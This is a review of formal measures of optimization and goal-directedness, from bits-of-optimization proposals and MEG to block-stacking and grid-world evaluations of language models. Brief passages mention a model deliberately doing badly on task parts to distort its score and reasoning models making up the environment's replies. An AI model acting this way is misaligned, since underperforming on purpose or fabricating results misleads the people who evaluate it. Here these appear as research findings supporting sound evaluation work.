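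### What one observed bit can unlock

Wentworth also asked how much optimization a system gains by observing its surroundings, and conjectured that each observed bit adds at most 1 bit of optimization. "Bits of optimization" has yet another meaning here, namely the most information that the outcome could carry about a goal given to the system at random. This measure is closely related to the goal revelation of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues.

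In a case that fits the conjecture, a light comes on if a switch and a hidden coin match. A system that can't see the coin can't control the light, so it scores 0 bits. If it can see the coin, it can turn the light on or off as the goal requires and scores 1 bit.

The conjecture turned out to be false. Suppose a system can send a million-bit message only if it also supplies a random 50-bit password. If it hasn't seen the password, it guesses correctly about once in 10¹⁵ tries, so it sends about a billionth of a bit on average. If it has, it sends a million bits, so observing 50 bits adds about a million bits of optimization. Observing even one bit can roughly double the total. If a 100-bit message gets through only when its last bit matches a hidden coin flip, a system that can see the coin sends 99 bits, and one that can't sends about 50 on average.

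This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's proof that each bit of information removes at most one extra bit of entropy. Without the password, nothing gets through, so the outcome is already almost perfectly predictable and there is hardly any entropy to remove. Wentworth was counting how many different outcomes a system can choose between, which a password can increase enormously.

*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a follow-up from April 2023, confirms that there is no limit to how much optimization one bit of observation can unlock, even if the laws of the toy world never destroy information. It also notes that the password is useful only to someone who knows how the lock works. The rules for the lock, written out in full, take more bits than the system gains in control. But real laws are regular, so people can store them in a much shorter form and reuse them.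 An engineer who wants to limit an AI's power by limiting what it can observe would therefore have to consider what the AI already knows and which systems in the world work like the lock.

### Six conditions and a proof

Shannon had shown that only one formula has three properties that a measure of uncertainty should have. In August 2023 MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to do the same for optimization. They wanted a score that depends on a baseline distribution, the distribution that a system actually achieves, and a utility function. They listed six formal conditions:

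1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number does not change the score.
3. Neither does adding a constant to them.
4. The score is 0 if the average utility is the same as under the baseline.
5. A higher average utility always gives a higher score.
6. If a system achieves one distribution with some probability and otherwise another, its score is the average of the two scores, weighted in the same way.

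The sixth condition, which they call convex-linearity, ensures that each single outcome has its own score, as each message does in information theory. They also wanted the measure to be "interesting and not weird", but did not define this formally. An interesting measure would lead to insights hard to reach by thinking about utility directly.

They proved that any measure that meets all six conditions is just average utility with a particular zero and unit. The main steps are short. By condition 6, the score is an average of numbers attached to the outcomes. By condition 5, these averages rank all gambles in the same order as average utility does. A standard theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the numbers are themselves a utility function for the same preferences, so they can differ from the original utilities only in their zero and unit. Condition 4 sets the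 zero at the baseline's average. The score must therefore be

a positive scale factor × (average utility achieved − average utility under the baseline).

The other conditions only restrict the scale factor. For example, dividing by the gap between the best and worst outcomes would give the 80 per cent mouse a score of 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took the result as fairly strong evidence that no interesting measure meets all six conditions, though they acknowledged that a cleverer scale factor might still yield one.

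They then checked earlier proposals against the list. Yudkowsky's measure fails conditions 1, 4 and 5. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely under the baseline. One system always achieves the middle outcome, and another achieves either the worst or the best with equal probability.

| | Average utility | Average optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle outcome | 3 | log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits |
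| Even chance of worst or best | 2 | ½ × 0 + ½ × log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits |

The gambler gets the higher score although its results are worse on average. The example also shows why condition 1 fails. The best outcome scores 1.58 bits as long as the middle one is even slightly worse, but the score suddenly drops to 0.58 bits when the middle outcome's utility reaches 4.

Altair does not consider this a fault, arguing that an optimizing process only moves the world up an ordering and that a utility function matters only to an agent that has to choose between gambles. A ball rolls downhill without any measure of how much better one position is than another. The objection is stronger for AI systems, which do have to choose between gambles.

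In their first post, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had tried to repair the measure by replacing baseline probability with a share of baseline utility, counted from the worst outcome. In the example, the best outcome has 4 of the 7 units of utility, so it scores log₂(7/4), or 0.81 bits. They rejected this measure because adding a terrible outcome that can never happen changes the scores, which is unsatisfactory whether the scores fall or rise. They wrote that such an outcome could make scores arbitrarily low, but in the example, an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the best outcome's score to 1.58 bits, the same as in Yudkowsky's version.

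Altair's 2012 proposal has a different weakness. It divides the gain in average utility by the size of the average utility, so the score changes when a constant is added to every utility. The mouse scores 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, but adding 10 to both utilities reduces this to about 0.03. Altair had suggested that utility might have a natural zero, at the point where a system has no resources left and can do nothing.

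One reader questioned conditions 4 and 5 themselves. Someone who wants money might earn more from a menial job than from robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it, yet the robbery seems to take more optimization. The reader concluded that a measure should reflect how difficult a result is to achieve, not how desirable it is. The reply was that people may want to give credit only for useful optimization.

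### Garrabrant's measure

Scott Garrabrant, who also works on agent foundations, suggested giving up condition 6. His approach starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of what anyone wants. The action's score is the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would achieve at least the same average utility as the action does. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measured disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

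With only two outcomes, the 80 per cent mouse wastes nothing, because any distribution that does as well must put at least 0.8 on the cheese. Its score is the divergence of the baseline from what it achieves:

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.2) = 0.32 bits.

The coin-tossing mouse now scores 0, as it should. If a system does worse than the baseline, its score is minus the smallest disturbance that would raise its average utility to the baseline's. A mouse that runs from the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores −0.28.

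In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, always achieving the middle outcome scores only 0.14 bits. It removes all uncertainty, but giving the three outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 would reach the same average utility with a much smaller change from the baseline. The even gamble on the worst and best outcomes scores −0.02 bits because its average utility is slightly below the baseline's, so the two systems are now in the right order.

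Without condition 6, single outcomes no longer have scores that average to the total. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to choose between the 80 per cent mouse and the coin-tossing one. The chosen mouse will reach the cheese 65 per cent of the time, which scores 0.07 bits, but the two mice's scores average 0.16 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compared this to having Shannon's entropy without the information content of each message.

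The formula also gives an infinite score to a mouse that always finds the cheese, because the divergence is infinite when an outcome possible under the baseline becomes impossible. Swapping the two distributions would fix this, giving the perfect mouse 1 bit and the 80 per cent mouse 0.28 bits, the same as its mutual information. Both versions measure disturbance in bits, so choosing between them requires a reason of the kind that a coding theorem provides for Shannon's quantities.

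MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought the most promising next step was to work out how scores should combine over a series of actions, but they had no plans to continue. They also wondered whether the search was misguided, since utility functions may already measure what people want to know about optimization. Shannon, by contrast, had something to add because probabilities don't directly measure information.

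## Goal-directedness as how well a goal predicts behaviour, 2018 to 2025

The measures in the last section score what a system achieves. Another group scores how well a goal predicts what the system does, which is close to Yudkowsky's requirement that a supposed preference help predict later events. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described different strategies for predicting behaviour. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what they know about the system's make-up. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. In Dennett's view, people are justified in saying that a system has goals to the extent that the intentional stance helps them predict its behaviour.

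*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than a goal of reaching the ground, which would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe by its mechanism ("start heating if the room is too cold") or by its goal ("keep the room near the chosen temperature"). AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words.

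### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. One hypothesis is that the system is a device, which follows some rule linking what it observes to what it does. The other is that it is an agent, which usually takes the best action for some goal but sometimes makes mistakes. Each hypothesis is a weighted mixture of many particular rules or goals, and each starts with a probability of one half. After watching the system, an observer applies Bayes' rule:

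probability of an agent = A ÷ (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed actions under the agent hypothesis and D is their probability under the device hypothesis.

"Agents and Devices" (2018) calculates the odds that a system is an agent pursuing a goal rather than a device following a fixed rule. Its test case is a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any of the balloons. A device reacted only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was almost certainly a device. For one that went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. For another that took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, they were about 100,000 to 1. The less efficient route gave stronger evidence because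 the balloon was hard to reach. The calculation therefore measures how confident an observer should be that the system has a goal, not how well or how single-mindedly it pursues that goal.

The same method works for the mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The agent model has one unknown, the error rate when seeking the cheese. The device model has two, the probability of turning left when the cheese is on the left and the probability of turning left when it is on the right. Suppose that every value of these unknowns is equally likely beforehand, that the cheese is on each side equally often, and that the mouse's success rate is 80 per cent on both sides. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 0.65 after 10 turns and 0.84 after 100. The evidence builds up slowly because the device model has only one more unknown than the agent model.

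The answer depends on the observer's starting weights, as Orseau and colleagues acknowledge. One option they considered gives less weight to rules and goals that take longer to describe or compute, but they noticed that nearly everything might then look like an agent, because the agent hypothesis includes a planning method with no added penalty. To compensate, they suggested doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description. This correction may be sensible, but the theory doesn't require that particular amount.

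### Testing for agents by changing the world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies two problems with this approach. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, each already has a short description, so assuming the system has a goal can't shorten that description much. The approach also considers only what the system actually does, not what it would do if circumstances changed. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

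They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if the effects of its actions changed. Their example is also a mouse. It starts in the middle of three squares, on ice, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way, so heading right gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, and gives it enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants the cheese will start heading left.

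A further experiment shows what the mouse wants for its own sake. The experimenter prevents the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, experiments like these reveal which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which belong to the same agent. One assumption is that agents always choose the best option, so the theorem does not cover the 80 per cent mouse. Another assumption fails when a person and a robot share a single goal, and the procedure then wrongly merges them into one agent.

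This test can distinguish the mouse from a clockwork toy with the same policy, which no measure based on the policy alone can do. If turning left started to move them right, the mouse could learn to turn the other way, but the toy could not. The toy is therefore not an agent, though the toy and its maker together might be, because the maker would have built it differently if the world had worked differently. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat and its designers, and of an AI policy that has stopped learning and the process that trained it.

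The result is yes or no, and depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese and records only the mouse's position, the procedure will label the position as the mouse's goal.

### How MEG works

MacDermott, who had worked on both *Discovering Agents* and the search for a measure of optimization, helped develop a measure that treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it, a researcher does the following:

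1. Choose a utility function, such as 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it.
2. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the policy that achieves it with the highest entropy, meaning that its actions are otherwise as random as possible. These policies represent agents with this goal at every level of competence.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the system does.
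4. Subtract the score that random guessing would get.

The second step uses a principle that Jaynes proposed in 1957, which is to choose the distribution that meets the known requirements and assumes as little as possible beyond them. As a formula,

MEG = average of [log M − log(1/n)], added up over all the system's decisions,

where M is the probability that the best-predicting policy gave to the action the system took, and n is the number of actions available.

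For a single decision, the maximum entropy policies give each action a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the average utility the action leads to. MacDermott and colleagues call β the rationality parameter. When β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the policy takes the best action more often, and when β is negative it favours the worst one.

With utilities of 1 and 0, a model mouse goes towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + 1). This equals 0.8 when β is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. A higher β would predict too few mistakes, and a lower one too many. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is

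0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing scores log(1/2), or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats (0.28 bits). A nat is the unit of information when the logarithms are natural.

In longer tasks, a program adjusts β step by step. It raises β if the real system gets more utility than the model policy and lowers β if the real system gets less. It stops when the two utilities are equal, which in this example happens when the model mouse and the real one both reach the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

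MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG does not depend on the zero or unit of utility. If reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1 rather than 0, the best β halves, but the predictions and the score stay the same. They built on an earlier method that fixes β at 1. With that method, doubling all the utilities would make a mouse that always reached the cheese look more goal-directed.

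They also proved that the score always lies between 0 and the sum of log n over all decisions. A system that acts at random scores 0, and one that exactly follows a single best policy scores the maximum. For one turn at the fork, the maximum is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. Tasks with more decisions or more options have a higher maximum, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

Finally, a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. If all its policies lead to the same average utility, the most random policy with that utility is to act completely at random, so the goal predicts the system's behaviour no better than chance.

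MEG also gives 0.28 bits to a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time, because that behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that does worse than chance could receive a negative score. This would distinguish the two mice, which capacity and empowerment cannot do.

### Why the mouse and the noisy line have the same number

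The telephone line that flips a fifth of its digits also has a capacity of 0.28 bits. Both calculations start with the 1 bit of uncertainty between two equally likely options and subtract the 0.72 bits that remain when one option has a probability of 0.8. For the line, the uncertainty is about what the sender transmitted, and for MEG it is about which way the mouse will turn.

The numbers can differ in less symmetrical cases. Suppose a mouse turns left whatever it sees, and the cheese is on the left nine times out of ten. Nobody can send a message through this mouse, so its capacity is 0. But it gets the cheese 90 per cent of the time, so the policy that best predicts its behaviour seeks the cheese but makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, and its MEG is 0.53 bits.

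For an observer, MEG measures both compression and evidence. Someone who knows where the cheese was can record the 80 per cent mouse's turns in 0.28 fewer bits per turn, on average, by using a code designed for a cheese-seeking mouse. After 100 typical turns, the odds in favour of a cheese-seeker over a coin-tosser have risen by a factor of more than 200 million. The calculation from *Agents and Devices* gives odds of only 5 to 1 for the same turns, because there the rival explanation is a device that reacts to the cheese.

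Shannon's theorem also makes 0.28 bits per use the limit on what people can send reliably over the line. MacDermott and colleagues have no such theorem about a mouse that scores 0.28 bits. The score doesn't imply any limit on how much cheese the mouse could get in another maze, or on how hard it would be to keep the mouse away from cheese.

### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. On each move, wind has a 30 per cent chance of carrying the agent one square further up than the move it chose. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

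Each policy received two scores. The first measures how well the environment's actual rewards predict the policy. The second uses a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicts the policy. In one experiment, the policy was always the best possible, but the goal grew from one square to four, which made the task easier.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
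|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The first score mostly fell as the goal covered more squares. A larger goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well and doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The second score stayed high because the best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted this better than the actual reward did. With a one-square goal, the second score should be at least as high as the first, since the network could come very close to representing the actual reward. It was lower because the search is not guaranteed to find the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound.

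In the other experiment, the agent took random actions some of the time. Both scores fell towards 0, as they should, but at different rates. With 10 per cent randomness, the second score was 26.1 and the first was 2.4, compared with 37.8 for the perfect policy with a one-square goal. A likely reason is that maximum entropy policies make mistakes that lose many points less often than mistakes that lose few. A policy that acts at random even beside a cliff loses a lot of points, and a maximum entropy policy with an equally low point total would act much more randomly everywhere. MEG therefore includes an assumption about how goal-directed systems make mistakes.

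### The limits its authors give

MacDermott and colleagues warn that records of past behaviour are not enough to compute MEG, because the computation requires running various policies in the environment. They also warn that it may be too slow for large problems.

The MEG score also depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the utility function can refer to the actions themselves, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to do exactly what it does. "Measuring Goal-Directedness" therefore argues that there is little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. If the variables leave out what a system is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. The paper advises treating MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, so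 a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

Finally, MEG describes behaviour only in the situations that arise. The mouse that always turns left scores 0.53 bits when the cheese is usually on the left, but 0 when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG after interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this for future work.

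### Agency and reference frames

In 2025 two groups questioned whether anyone can measure agency without such choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard account with four conditions and argues that each requires a reference choice. The paper calls the set of four choices a reference frame.

- An agent needs a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.
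- It must be the source of its own actions, like a bird flapping its wings and unlike a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. Kenton and colleagues have a test for roughly this, but the result depends on the choice of variables.
- It must have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could have the goal of doing just that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Someone needs a principle for dismissing such goals.
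- It must adapt. A fixed rule that gives different actions in different situations is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

The last choice separates the mouse from the clockwork toy. The toy adapts in the first sense, because it turns towards the cheese wherever the cheese is, but not in the second.

The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of frames, a formal proof and a principle for choosing a frame to later work. They also call the choices arbitrary, but their examples don't show this. There may be good reasons for counting a stick as part of a robot or not, such as whether the robot can put it down. Abel and colleagues mention one possible principle, based on Dennett, which is to choose the frame that best predicts or explains the system.

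McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved a related result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They interpret a system as having a goal and beliefs about its surroundings, and the interpretation fits if the system's behaviour would be the best possible given that goal and those beliefs. Every system has at least one interpretation that fits, though it may be trivial. For example, any behaviour is ideal for a mouse that believes nothing it does will make a difference. Several interpretations can fit the same system, which McGregor and colleagues consider a strength because taking the intentional stance is itself a choice. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, proposed a stricter check, which requires a system's internal workings to be consistent with its having beliefs and acting on them.

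### The missing cheese and the second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Several of their arguments use MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse.

In one version, the maze has no cheese. All strategies are then equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG gives the opposite result: the mouse scores 0 because it cannot affect whether it gets cheese. They accept this score in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in this maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. The behaviours are equal only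 in that none provides any evidence of the goal, because MEG measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does, not how close a system comes to the highest possible score.

The example does reveal a different weakness. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze also scores 0 for getting cheese, though most people would say it was looking for cheese. Researchers would have to put cheese in the maze to test whether it was. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem by comparing a model's performance with the best its abilities would allow.

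In another version, two mice smell the cheese, watch each other and move at the same time. Rajcic and Søgaard draw a causal diagram in which each mouse's decision influences the other's. MEG's definition requires a diagram without loops, so it doesn't apply to this one. But if the mice move at the same time, each can react only to the other's earlier moves, so a diagram with separate variables for each moment would have no loop.

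Rajcic and Søgaard also object that such models assume that other agents' decisions do not affect an agent's utility. MEG doesn't need this assumption. Suppose the second mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and a coin toss decides who eats if both arrive. Going to the cheese is worth 0.6 to the first mouse instead of 1, so the best β rises from 1.39 to 2.31, but the first mouse still scores 0.28 bits.

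Working out what two perfectly rational rivals would do can be extremely hard, because each has to reason about the other. Scoring one mouse against the other's actual policy avoids that problem. But it treats that policy as fixed, so it could miss a strategy that works only because the other mouse changes its policy in response.

Their question about how precisely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. In a maze with one piece of cheese, these goals predict the same behaviour and get the same score. An experimenter could separate some of them by offering other food, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. CliffWorld has a similar problem. With a four-square goal, the policy was the best possible for the actual reward, but that reward scored 18.9 and the best utility function found scored 35.4.

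Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided researchers make their assumptions clear and use the measures only where appropriate.

### Telling wants from mistakes

No amount of observation would remove all of the ambiguity. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A mouse that always goes to the cheese might want cheese and plan well, hate cheese and always choose what it wants least, or want nothing and follow a rule.

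Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, a common way to settle such questions, doesn't work here. Turning the cheese-lover into the cheese-hater only requires reversing both the reward and the planner, so the two explanations are about equally simple. The explanation with no wants needs little more than a description of the behaviour, so it is among the simplest. They also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of a human's wants and biases would be more complex than these.

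MEG limits the possible planners by assuming that mistakes are random and less likely the worse they are. Even so, it can't distinguish the cheese-lover from the cheese-hater unless researchers assume that a system doing better than chance wants what it gets. The test in *Discovering Agents* has the same problem, because a mouse that reliably chose what it wanted least would also adapt to the ice. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. They think people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want.

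### Whether the choices are as harmless as they are for entropy

A defender of these measures could reply that entropy also has no value until someone chooses the variables. Jaynes showed with his example of two kinds of argon that this is not a problem in thermodynamics, because people who choose the same variables agree on the entropy and can check what the theory predicts if they add another variable.

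MEG meets part of this standard, because two researchers who choose the same environment, variables and utility function will calculate the same score. But different measures of agency give conflicting results, as the following cases show. The probabilities come from the *Agents and Devices* method, with the same assumptions as before.

| | MEG | Probability of an agent after 10 turns | Agent in the test from *Discovering Agents*? |
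|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent mouse, cheese equally likely on either side | 0.28 bits | 0.65 | Yes, if it can learn |
| Clockwork toy with the same policy | 0.28 bits | 0.65 | No |
| Mouse that always turns left, cheese on the left nine times in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.15 | No |

The third mouse has the highest MEG, but by the second method it is probably a device. Different thermometers also disagreed, but they ranked bodies by temperature in much the same order, and physicists later found small corrections that reconciled their readings. Nobody has a correction that would reconcile these measures of goal-directedness. Some pairs of measures might agree only because their methods are not independent. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, for instance, use Bayes' rule, as Orseau and colleagues do, and describe part of their method as a rough approximation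 to that earlier one.

MacDermott and colleagues proved one theorem about how MEG changes with the choice of variables. If a system's actions can affect an outcome only through certain other variables, the system's score for those variables must be at least as high as its score for the outcome. For example, the positions of the mouse and the cheese together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese, so a researcher who records both positions must find a score of at least 0.28 bits. A researcher who records only the mouse's position will find a score of 0, because the mouse goes each way equally often. The theorem also implies that a system with a goal for next week must show signs of a goal for tomorrow, so researchers would not have to wait a week to detect it.

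This is a little like the rule for adding a variable to entropy, but it only relates one score to another, whereas Jaynes's chemists could check their rule with a piston. The nearest equivalent test for goals would be to infer a goal in one setting and use it to predict behaviour in another. If the cheese became equally likely to be on either side, a cheese-seeker that makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time should still get it 90 per cent of the time, but the mouse that always turns left would get it only half the time. MEG's definition doesn't cover new settings, so a wrong prediction would show that the researcher had inferred the wrong goal, not that MEG was a bad measure.

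## Goal-directedness scores for language models, 2024 to 2026

MEG is hard to compute for a language model because researchers would have to run many other policies in the model's environment. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* starts from this problem and notes that researchers usually test definitions of goal-directedness only in toy settings.

A low score also doesn't reveal its cause. The 80 per cent mouse scores 0.28 bits whether it sees badly or doesn't much care about cheese. AI developers would want to know which, because a model that can't do a task needs different treatment from one that can but doesn't. Since 2024 researchers have tried several scores that are easier to compute for language models.

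### A classifier for goal-directed networks

Xu and Rivera start with three ways of generating a policy at random:

- Pick any policy, with all policies equally likely.
- Give every state of the environment a random reward, then find a policy that collects nearly as much reward as possible.
- Do the same, but put rewards in only a few states, so that a good policy usually has to plan many steps ahead.

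They score a policy by how many times more likely it is under one of these methods than under a method higher up the list. There are too many possible rewards to calculate this directly, so they generated equal numbers of policies by two methods and trained a classifier to predict which method produced each one. If the classifier gives a policy a probability of 0.8 of coming from the more goal-directed method, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In small environments with 10 states, the most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in place. High-scoring policies did so less and kept more states within reach.

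Training normally grades a language model on how well it predicts every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Xu and Rivera trained some copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, this way on maths problems. They graded other copies on only one token per text, as an analogy for an environment with few rewards. They then trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text. On copies trained with a different set of maths problems, the classifier still placed those graded on ten tokens between the one-token copies and the fully graded ones.

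The classifier had found something that carries over between datasets, but it may not be goal-directedness. Its labels record how Xu and Rivera trained each copy, not whether the copy pursued goals. If the graded token is chosen at random, one-token training pushes a model in the same direction, on average, as grading every token, but with more noise. The classifier may have learned to recognize that noise.

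### Comparing performance with ability

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, from April 2025, tries to separate ability from the will to use it. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance the model's abilities allow − random performance).

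A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. If chance is 50 per cent, a mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6, if it could always find the cheese when it tried, and 1 if 80 per cent is the best it can do. A mouse that could always find the cheese but runs away from it 80 per cent of the time scores −0.6.

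The zero and unit of utility cancel out of this ratio, as they should, but the score still depends on the baseline. If the baseline were an idle mouse that never reaches the cheese, the mouse that could always succeed would score 0.8 instead of 0.6.

The difficult part is finding out how well a model could do given its abilities. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that they could break into parts, tested each model on the parts separately, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had on its own. All the tasks involve three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high.

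| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | Work out, from a list of heights, how to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Work out the two towers and build them, despite interference |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, then plan and build the two towers |

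Measurements are typically off by 10 per cent, but a model can repeat them any number of times. Averaging 25 readings of a 10-centimetre block reduces the typical error from 1 centimetre to 0.2. The interference is a 20 per cent chance that a random action replaces the model's own, and a 20 per cent chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage appears in the environment's reply.

The experimenters tested how well a model can measure by asking it only for the height of a single block and recording its errors. Their simulation adds similar errors to the true heights of a set of blocks, picks the two that look tallest, and records their true combined height.

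Suppose, with invented figures, that the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high. The tallest two-block tower is 18 centimetres, and a tower of two random blocks averages 16. If the simulated towers average 17.8 centimetres and the model's actual towers average 17.2, the model's score is (17.2 − 16)/(17.8 − 16), or 0.67.

### What eight models did with the blocks

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 random seeds for each task and part. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, but they also seemed to score slightly below it whenever they had to measure the blocks themselves.

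Measuring too little was a common reason. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower without taking them. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built towers about as well within the plan-and-execute task as when building was the whole task, so models did not get worse at everything in longer tasks.

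The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with exceptions among the Gemini models, when the experimenters ranked each model by how many times it measured a single block or how persistently it rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that the score reflects a stable trait.

Prompts had a modest effect. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still performed well below what its measured abilities allowed.

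The score depends on models using more of their ability on the parts of a task than on the whole. Everitt and colleagues argue that short tasks need less goal-directedness, and the drop in measuring supports them. But a model that underuses its ability equally on both will look less able than it is and score close to 1, as will one that deliberately does badly on the parts. The test also covers only the goal in the prompt. If a developer has trained a model to keep its answers short, taking few measurements could be a sign that it is pursuing that goal well.

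The experimenters also tried reasoning models, which write out their thinking at length before they act, but left them out because the models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The published scores therefore may not hold for later models, many of which reason this way.

### The useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square, one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, they generated 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each grid.

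Every step the model took on open floors was on a shortest route, but only 67 per cent of its steps in mazes were. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a habit such as heading for the top right.

In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to collect a key first. It succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless, and the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Of the steps it took off the best route, 75 per cent were towards the key. They also built grids with two equally short routes and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, while a walker with no preference would do so in about half. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in matching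 grids with no key.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys lead to progress. Everitt's ratio would count a detour to the key only as a failure to pursue the goal in the prompt, and would not show that the failures tended to lead toward the key.

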